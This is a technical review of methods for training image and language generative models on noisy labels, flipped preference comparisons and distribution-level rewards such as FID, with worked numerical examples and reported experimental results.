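For each label, a diffusion model learns a score function, which gives the direction in which to change a partly noised picture to make it more probable given that label. Na and colleagues prove that the score function for a label that is sometimes wrong is a weighted average of the score functions for the true classes. The weight of each class is its probability given both the label and the noised picture. For a lightly noised picture of a dog labelled "cat", nearly all the weight is on "dog". If 80% of the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and 20% show dogs, the weights are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog" when noise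 has hidden the animal.

The method therefore computes the network's prediction for every plausible class and trains their weighted average rather than the prediction for the label alone. If the weights are right, the part of the network that responds to "cat" learns only from cats. The weights come from the rates of mislabeling and a separate classifier trained on the noisy labels. Estimating those rates from the noisy labels worked as well as knowing them, with a class-wise FID of 15.83.

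Na and colleagues also tested the method on Clothing-1M, a million clothing pictures from shopping websites, of which only about 62% are correctly labeled. FID improved from 6.67 to 4.94, but classifier accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 47.8%. One possible reason is that the method assumes mislabeling doesn't depend on the picture, while in real data it does. For example, a jacket that looks like a coat is mislabeled more often than an ordinary jacket.

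The method also stops helping when most labels are wrong. Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, found that it did no better than ordinary training on two-dimensional test data with 80% label noise. Their alternative starts with blank labels and gradually fills them in. A small added network learns to predict each picture's label, and a running average of its predictions replaces the original label. This relies on neural networks' tendency to fit correct labels before memorizing wrong ones, so the updates have to stop before the memorizing starts. The stopping rule is empirical, which is a problem for a developer who has no correct labels to test it on.

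### Choosing the best by noisy scores

Noise in the scores does more damage when a developer uses them to choose outputs. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With exact scores, keeping the top 10% of outputs raises mean quality by φ(1.282)/0.1 = 1.755 standard deviations, where 1.282 is the cutoff and φ gives the height of the bell curve at that point.

Now add independent, bell-shaped noise with variance τ². The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + τ²), so the top 10% score 1.755·√(1 + τ²) on average. The expected quality of an output with score y is y/(1 + τ²), because part of a high score is usually luck. The gain in quality is therefore

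1.755 / √(1 + τ²).

If the noise has the same variance as quality, the true gain is 1.24. The selected outputs have an average score of 2.48, so half of the apparent improvement is noise. The errors average zero over all the outputs but +1.24 in the selected tenth. Retraining on those outputs and reporting their old scores would therefore show twice the true gain. Scoring the same outputs afresh would correct this.

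Averaging several ratings per output reduces the noise, but isn't always the best use of a fixed number of ratings. Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 ratings and needs 100 outputs, and the noise in a single rating has the same variance as the outputs' quality. Rating 1,000 outputs once each and keeping the top tenth raises average quality by 1.24 standard deviations. Rating 250 outputs four times each is more accurate, but the developer must then keep 40% of them, and the gain falls to 0.86. If the noise variance is nine times the variance in quality, rating 500 outputs twice each does slightly better than rating 1,000 once each (0.60 against 0.56). These figures assume that generating more outputs costs nothing.

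A reward model gives the same picture the same score every time, so repeated scoring doesn't average out the model's errors. The generator can learn to exploit those errors.

### Flipped comparisons

If people truly prefer answer A to answer B with probability π, and each recorded comparison has a probability ε of being reversed, the data show a preference of

(1 − ε)π + ε(1 − π) = ε + (1 − 2ε)π.

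If 20% of preference labels are flipped at random, a true preference probability of 0.9 appears as 0.74. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the log-odds of this probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), which fall from 2.20 to 1.05.

| True preference | Preference in the data | True log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

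The better answer is still preferred as long as fewer than half of the comparisons are reversed. But the strongest preferences shrink the most, and none can have log-odds above ln 4, or about 1.39. An answer with a disastrous error then looks little worse than one with an ordinary error. Strengthening the tilt can't fully restore the differences, because it multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor.

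Systematic errors can reverse the preference that the labels record. Suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, but in 30% of comparisons the rater picks the longer answer regardless. The short answer then wins only 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of the recorded comparisons. If 30% of the labels were flipped at random instead, it would still win 54%. Collecting more comparisons with the same bias makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

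### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give a corrected loss for random flips. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary loss when w is the recorded winner and l the recorded loser. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)·L(w, l) − ε·L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

We can check this by calling the loss A with the true label and B with the reversed label. The numerator is (1 − ε)A − εB with probability 1 − ε, and (1 − ε)B − εA with probability ε. On average the B terms cancel and (1 − 2ε)A remains, so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives A. The flips therefore don't change the corrected loss on average, but they do make it noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues show that reaching the same accuracy takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times for 20% flips and 25 times for 40%.

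Conservative DPO, an older remedy, adds the reversed loss, whereas the corrected version subtracts it. Adding it makes the model less confident, which the flipped labels have already done. At ε = 0.2, the preference of 0.74 in the data becomes 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or about 0.64, the same as if a second round of random flips had been applied to the labels at that rate.

Experiments support this analysis. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped. The sentiment classifier that had supplied the true preferences also scored the results. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99, the same as training on correct comparisons. The correction also works for reward models. Reinforcement learning scored 0.78 with a reward model trained on the flipped data, and 0.94 when the reward model was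 trained with the corrected loss.

On dialogue data, the researchers had to assume a flip rate and chose 10%. The corrected loss improved Llama-2-7b's win rate by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for the conservative version.

A correction that assumes a single flip rate can't repair label flips that favor some kinds of answer. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated both random and systematic flips, using preferences that depended on known features. With random flips, the corrected loss reduced the relative error of the estimated preferences from 0.63 to 0.41, mostly by restoring their strength. The error in their direction stayed at 0.38. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, the error in direction was 0.59 with or without the correction.

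Bias toward whichever answer comes first is easier to handle. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that even when "first is better" and "second is better" labels are flipped at different rates, the problem reduces to one with a single flip rate, because swapping the two answers also swaps the label.

### Finding the wrong comparisons

Several recent methods try to estimate how reliable each comparison is. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the probability that a label is flipped as a function of the comparison's features. If that model is right, training with enough data gives the result that correct labels would have given. However, the proof that the flip model converges quickly assumes an accurate initial reward model, which is hard to get from noisy labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under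 Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns weights for the comparisons and allows the flip rate to depend on both the comparison and its direction.

Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight from 0 to 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, ½ ignores it, and 0 reverses it. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the weights. A penalty keeps each weight at 1 unless the model's predictions clearly contradict the label.

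They tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 20,000 comparisons. The table shows how often a reward model preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained by ordinary DPO with no added flips, so 50% is a draw. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, estimates whether each comparison is correct, flipped or tied.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
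|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Corrected loss | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The corrected loss performed worse even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. With 30% of labels flipped, it would need about six times as many comparisons to offset the noise, but the number of comparisons was fixed. The performance of the two methods that assess each comparison stayed about the same.

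However, it is doubtful that they did so by finding the wrong labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped comparisons no more often than chance, yet it did as well as the reliability weights, which were about twice as accurate at targeting them. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on data with no added flips. This may be because the original data already contained errors, or because the methods keep the model from fitting any comparison too closely. Applying the same amount of correction to randomly chosen comparisons would help distinguish these explanations.

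It is also impossible to tell from a single label whether it was flipped or reflects an honest minority opinion. Suppose 20% of comparisons are flipped and people truly prefer A to B 90% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, an average of 26 labels will favor B, of which 18 are flips and 8 are honest minority opinions. Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If a comparison is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knows that the true preference is 0.9 will misjudge whether the label was flipped in at least 10% of cases. For a true preference of 0.6, the figure is at least 40%.

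### When the group average is the better signal

If individual labels are very noisy but unbiased, the group average may be the only thing a developer knows precisely. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3. When one output is better than another by one standard deviation of quality, their scores put them in the right order only 59% of the time. The mean of 10,000 scores, however, is accurate to within about 0.06, which is good enough to compare two models or check a target.

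Sometimes there are no labels for individual examples. For instance, a laboratory instrument can give a precise average over an enormous number of molecules without measuring any one of them. Researchers who match molecular simulations to such averages have no better signal.

The argument for aggregate targets is weaker when the average is computed from individual scores the developer already has, because the average adds no information to those scores. Independent, unbiased noise in the scores also cancels out over many training steps if each score changes the model only slightly. In this example, a reward-based update would need roughly ten times as many outputs to be as reliable as one with exact scores, but it would still point in the right direction on average. Aggregate targets have the advantage when the alternative treats each label as correct, as in keeping only the top-scoring outputs,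 or when the average comes from a separate, more precise measurement.

Collecting several ratings per output can make feedback on individual outputs useful again. Averaging k independent ratings divides the noise variance by k. To get a correlation of 0.9 between average rating and quality, the developer needs 39 ratings per output in the example above, but only five if noise and quality have equal variance. If yes-or-no labels are wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority vote of nine about 2%. One expert with a noise variance of 1 is as accurate as the average of nine ordinary raters who each have a noise variance of 9.

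These gains depend on raters answering the same question and making independent errors. The nine people who rated each picture for Collins and colleagues had different uses in mind, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide. Averaging their scores treats real differences in purpose as noise. If all nine raters favor bright colors, their agreement makes a biased score look reliable.

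Only a better source of labels can expose a shared bias, but it doesn't have to cover the whole dataset. For Clothing-1M, Na and colleagues estimated the rates of mislabeling from 25,000 pictures, a fortieth of the collection, that had both correct and noisy labels. An expert would have to check about 900 pictures of women to measure a classifier's 90% sensitivity to within 2 percentage points.

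## Training on both signals at once

Rewarding individual outputs can improve quality but reduce variety, so several methods also train the model to match a distribution, which can protect variety without improving quality. But a distance such as FID gives one number for a whole set of outputs, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each output. A developer can score each output by how much it contributes to the match, though that contribution isn't the same as the output's quality.

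### The change in FID when one picture is removed

For picture j, the leave-one-out reward in *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* is

rⱼ = D(all pictures except j) − D(all pictures),

where D is the set's distance from real photographs. (A sentence below the paper's equation has the sign backwards, but its appendix agrees with the equation.) To save time, D compares only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature and ignores how features vary together. With a single feature, it is

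D = (μ − μ_real)² + (σ − σ_real)².

Suppose that feature is the size of the animal in the picture, and that real photographs have a mean size of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A model draws four good pictures of animals of size 4 and one picture of a two-headed animal of size 9. The five sizes have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so D is zero. Without the two-headed animal, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is 0 and D is 5. Without one of the good pictures, D is about 0.09. The reward is therefore 5 for the two-headed animal and about 0.09 for each good picture. GRPO's normalization turns these rewards into advantages of +2 and −0.5, so training makes the two-headed animal more probable and the good pictures less probable.

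Adding a reward of w for each good picture changes this only if w is greater than 4.91. A good picture of size 9 would earn 5 + w, more than any other picture, so the combined reward favors drawing large animals well if the model sometimes does so. If it always draws them badly, the developer's choice of w determines whether the model learns to draw them anyway or to avoid them. The right w also depends on the number of pictures in the set. With 500 pictures in the same proportions, each two-headed animal would earn only about 0.0001.

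Like the method of Yang and colleagues, this one keeps running averages instead of relying on a single batch of 144 pictures. At each step, the new average is half the old average and half the current batch, so removing a picture affects only the batch's half. With running averages, the method reached an FID of 3.83, compared with 4.06 when the reward used only the current batch.

The researchers tested the method on LlamaGen, which generates ImageNet pictures piece by piece, as a language model writes text. They trained it for 600 steps, with equal weight on the FID reward, CLIPScore and HPS. They added a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more possible next pieces.

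| Model | FID before | FID after | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-B (smallest) | 7.06 | 6.31 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| LlamaGen-L | 4.64 | 3.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| LlamaGen-XL | 3.96 | 3.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The smallest model's pictures became more realistic by this measure but covered less of the variety in real photographs, yet its FID still improved. Its recall also fell in CLIP's feature space, from 0.26 to 0.22, so the drop in coverage isn't limited to Inception's features.

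Further runs with LlamaGen-L show what each part of the training does.

| Training of LlamaGen-L | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.64 | 197 |
| FID reward only | 4.07 | 184 |
| CLIPScore and HPS only | 6.21 | 220 |
| All three rewards | 3.83 | 216 |
| All three, no entropy bonus | 4.96 | 229 |
| All three, no KL penalty | 10.14 | 343 |

The FID reward alone improved FID but lowered the Inception Score, while the two rewards for single pictures raised the Inception Score but worsened FID. Combining all three rewards improved both metrics, and FID was better than with the FID reward alone. But the FID reward couldn't prevent drift by itself. Without the KL penalty, FID more than doubled even though it was part of the reward.

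With guidance, people judged the tuned LlamaGen-L's picture more realistic than the base model's in 117 pairs and less realistic in 102, with 41 ties, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). They preferred the tuned model's pictures more clearly, by 135 to 94, when judging which better matched five real photographs. Without guidance, they judged the tuned model's picture more realistic by 318 to 149. Guidance doubles the computation needed to generate a picture, so the practical benefit of tuning may be that the model can do without it. The study didn't include a model trained only on CLIPScore and HPS, so it can't show whether the FID reward made any visible difference.

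### One reward for fifty pictures

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, score small groups of pictures instead. They first generate 5,000 pictures, the same number from each class. During training, the model draws 50 new pictures, which replace 50 old ones from the same classes. The reward is the negative FID of the updated set, and all 50 new pictures share it. The method compares many such replacements, trains only on the best quarter, and generates a new set of 5,000 every ten steps.

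Sharing one reward among 50 pictures makes it less informative about each of them. If the pictures contribute independently, the reward has a correlation of only 1/√50, or about 0.14, with any one picture's contribution. A bad picture in a high-scoring group gets the same credit as the other 49. Replacing 1% of the set changed FID by only about 0.3%, so the differences between groups are also small, and normalization then scales them up to full-sized advantages. Li and colleagues also tried replacing 100 or 200 pictures at a time, but 50 worked best.

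On SiT, another ImageNet generator, training on the FID reward lowered the base model's FID from 8.30 to 5.77, while training on ImageReward scores for single pictures raised it to 34.26. In the paper's examples, the ImageReward model's pictures look alike and have strange rainbow patterns.

FID is a biased measure for comparing these two models, since only one was trained on it. The printed examples do support the claim that ImageReward training went wrong, but it may have been a weak baseline. ImageReward scores how well a picture fits a text, and the only text here was "an image of" followed by the class name. Li and colleagues also trained both models until their rewards stopped rising, and they list a KL penalty of zero among their settings. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a nonzero KL penalty prevented most of the damage from rewards for single pictures.

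The improvement over the base model is better supported, because it also appears in features that the reward didn't use. The Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features fell from 230 to 165, and precision rose from 0.698 to 0.729. The two measures of variety moved in opposite directions. Recall fell from 0.753 to 0.726, while coverage, the share of real pictures with a generated one close by, rose from 0.870 to 0.895. Li and colleagues report no human comparison.

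Training is also limited in practice because it requires a sampler that adds random noise at each step, and the gains were negligible with the deterministic sampler that developers normally use for speed. Li and colleagues therefore tried using the reward to choose how to average eight saved versions of a model. FID improved from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smaller of two models and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the larger, although the starting models already used averages chosen by an extensive search. A group score suits this task well because each set of averaging weights defines a whole model, so the credit does not have to be divided among pictures.

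### A class target for each face

A developer who wants equal numbers of men and women can avoid the problem of ambiguous faces by giving each face its own target. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) does this with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one set into another with the least total change.

For gender, the model generates 24 pictures for a prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face is a woman's. The method then randomly draws 24 labels from the target distribution, in which "woman" and "man" are equally likely. It assigns these labels to the faces with the least total change in the classifier's probabilities. With two classes, the faces rated most female get the "woman" labels. Repeating the draw and assignment many times shows how often each face gets each label.

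A face gets a training target only if it receives the same label in at least 80% of the draws, regardless of how certain the classifier is. With 24 faces, the binomial distribution implies that the ten rated most female get the target "woman", the ten rated most male get the target "man", and the four in the middle get none. If only five of the 24 faces are women's, the next five in the ranking are men's faces that also get the target "woman".

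The loss for a face with a target is −ln p, where p is the classifier's probability for the target class. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.05 when p is 0.95. A batch of nearly ambiguous faces would have the right average probability but a high loss, and training would push ten faces toward one class and ten toward the other.

Shen and colleagues add two loss terms that constrain each picture. One keeps the picture similar to the one the original model generates from the same noise, with a weaker penalty if the face has to change class. The other keeps each face close to the most similar face in a collection of real photographs. Both terms make the model less likely to meet the class target with unnatural faces, though neither measures quality directly.

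Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduced the average difference between the shares of men and women from 0.67 to 0.23 on 50 occupations that weren't used in training. The test used 60 pictures per occupation and a separately trained classifier. A perfectly balanced model would still score about 0.10 by chance.

The result depended on which part of the model they trained. Training the part that reads the prompt gave the 0.23, training the part that draws the picture gave 0.22, and training both gave 0.17. But training the drawing part sometimes damaged skin texture and produced faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and a person to the other, so the best score didn't identify the best model. Using a separate classifier to score the images doesn't fully solve this problem, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. The model also seemed more likely to blend male and female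 features when it was trained on many kinds of prompts at once. The evidence for these flaws comes from looking at examples, not from a systematic count.

A more recent method, from *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (Luan, Ng and Ling, 2026), controls the shares during generation, without retraining the model. It generates a batch, measures the batch's distance from the target shares, and calculates small changes to each denoising step that would reduce that distance. It usually repeats this about ten times, with a penalty on the size of the changes. For a model trained on face photographs, the total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.21 to 0.023 for three age groups and from 0.56 to 0.028 for four racial categories. FID improved slightly in both cases.

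However, this method goes back to averaging the classifier's probabilities over the batch, so a batch of ambiguous faces could meet the target. The penalty limits how much pictures change but doesn't favor clear faces over ambiguous ones. Luan and colleagues don't name a separate classifier for measuring the shares, so the results don't rule out faces that the steering classifier misclassifies. The FID values are also uncertain because they come from only 960 pictures, fewer than the number of Inception features.

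### The derivative of a distance

Passaro and colleagues give a general recipe for turning a distance between distributions into a reward for each output. They call it Distributional Functional Rewards. It uses the first variation of the distance, which is the rate at which the distance changes when the model's distribution gains a little probability at the output x. If R is the distance and r(x) the ordinary reward, the output earns

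r(x) − λ · (first variation of R at x),

where λ sets the strength of the second term. An output that would bring the distributions closer together earns extra reward.

For the one-feature distance D, the extra reward is λ times

2(μ_real − μ)(x − μ) + ((σ_real − σ)/σ)·((x − μ)² − σ²).

If a model draws animals of sizes 3 and 5 equally often, μ is 4 and σ is 1. With the same real photographs as before, the formula gives −2 for size 3, +2 for size 5 and +34 for size 9. A rare animal of size 9 gets +34 whether it has one head or two. Once the mean and standard deviation match, the formula gives zero for every size, but the leave-one-out reward favored the two-headed animal even though the match was already exact.

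With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal model is again an exponential tilt of the base model, now with the combined reward in the exponent. This reward depends on the final distribution, so the equation has to be solved for both at once. Recall the model that draws two styles equally often, where one style scores 0.2 higher. With β = 0.05, it ends up using that style in 98% of pictures. Now add a penalty λ(s − ½)², where s is the style's share. The odds then satisfy

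ln(s/(1 − s)) = (0.2 − 2λ(s − ½))/0.05.

With λ = 1, the solution gives the higher-scoring style a share of about 59%, so the other style remains. However, the penalty on the share doesn't correct flaws that the ordinary reward misses within a style.

Passaro and colleagues use the base model's distribution as the target, rather than real photographs. Their method protects the variety the model already has, but it also pushes the model back toward its old flaws. Their main version computes an MMD on the image model's internal representation of each picture, so it needs no separate feature network. The extra reward works like the one in Diamant and Trippe's kernel method, but it uses distances instead of similarities and compares only pictures made for the same prompt.

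The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5, with rewards for drawing the correct objects and for writing the correct text. At equal reward, the pictures were up to 29% more diverse than with a KL penalty alone, and the model stayed up to 12% closer to the base model. The MMD version scored 0.95 for correct objects, with 9% more diversity and 7% more training time. A version that rewarded visual differences directly scored 0.96 for correct text, with 17% more diversity. The MMD result is the stronger evidence, because a gain in diversity is less surprising when the model is rewarded for making pictures that look different.

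### Preferences between groups

People can also judge groups directly. If a language model has to pick a random digit, nobody has a reason to prefer 3 to 5, but ten different digits are a better set of answers than ten 3s. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, adapt direct preference optimization to such judgments. The loss for a preferred group W and a rejected group L is

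−log σ( β·mean over W of log(p(x)/b(x)) − β·mean over L of log(p(x)/b(x)) ).

This loss replaces each single answer's term in the ordinary loss with a group average. It pushes every output in the preferred group up equally and every output in the rejected group down equally, so an output's net push is its share of the preferred group minus its share of the rejected group. If the preferred group is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the rejected group is 3, 3, 3, 4, the net push is +¼ each for 1 and 2, −½ for 3, and zero for 4. A garbled answer that appeared once in the preferred group and never in the rejected group would also get +¼.

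Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to pick random whole numbers from a given range, using about 3,000 pairs of groups of answers. On 100 new prompts, they compared how evenly the models spread their probability. The group version of preference optimization beat the ordinary version on 80% of prompts, and the group version of IPO, a related method, beat ordinary IPO on 95%. However, the ordinary versions also beat supervised fine-tuning on 98% or 99% of prompts. At the start of training, the update from random pairs of single answers is the same on average as the group update, so single comparisons already provide much of the information. They become a problem later because some pairs favor 3 over 5 and others favor 5 over 3, and the ordinary loss pushes the model to fit each pair.

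Wang and colleagues also report that group comparisons lead to less gender and racial bias in generated images than single comparisons do, and to better results when preference labels are noisy. Averaging explains the second finding. Suppose a developer knows only that model A is generally better than model B, and labels every answer from A as preferred. If A's answer is better 60% of the time, 40% of single comparisons have the wrong label. If the developer instead compares groups of nine answers, and differences in quality follow a bell curve, A's group has the higher average about 78% of the time, so about 22% of the labels are wrong. But training still reinforces the poor answers in A's group along with the good ones.

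### Checking the individual outputs

All these methods can give a poor output positive credit, so the developer has to check individual outputs even when the group score improves. The most direct check is the pass rate, the share of outputs without a failure. The developer decides in advance what counts as a failure, such as an extra limb, an invalid molecule or a face of uncertain gender, and has people judge random samples of outputs from before and after training. Small samples can miss a substantial rise in failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 700 outputs from each model.

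If the outputs have scores, the average of the worst 5% shows rare failures better than the overall mean does. Suppose one model scores 6 on every picture, while another scores 7 on 95% of them and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher mean, 6.65 against 6, but its worst 5% average zero. People should look at some of the lowest-scoring outputs to find out what went wrong, and also at randomly chosen ones, because an automatic score can miss flaws that training has introduced.

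Precision and recall should be reported separately because FID can improve while one of them gets worse, as happened with LlamaGen-B. Both metrics still depend on the feature network.

For that reason, the developer should repeat the measurements in several feature spaces, including at least one that wasn't used in training or in choosing when to stop. The fall in DINOv2 distance is better evidence for Li and colleagues' method than the fall in FID. To check class shares, the developer should likewise use a separate classifier and have people label some of the tuned model's pictures.

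The last check is a blind comparison, in which people see outputs for the same prompt in random order without knowing which model made them. People can judge quality from one picture per model, but they need to see a group of pictures from each to judge variety. The comparison should include models trained on each signal alone, because a preference for the combined method could otherwise come entirely from one signal. It also needs enough pairs to detect a small preference. If the 117 to 102 result for LlamaGen-L reflected a real preference of about 53%, confirming it would take roughly 1,700 pairs, not counting ties.
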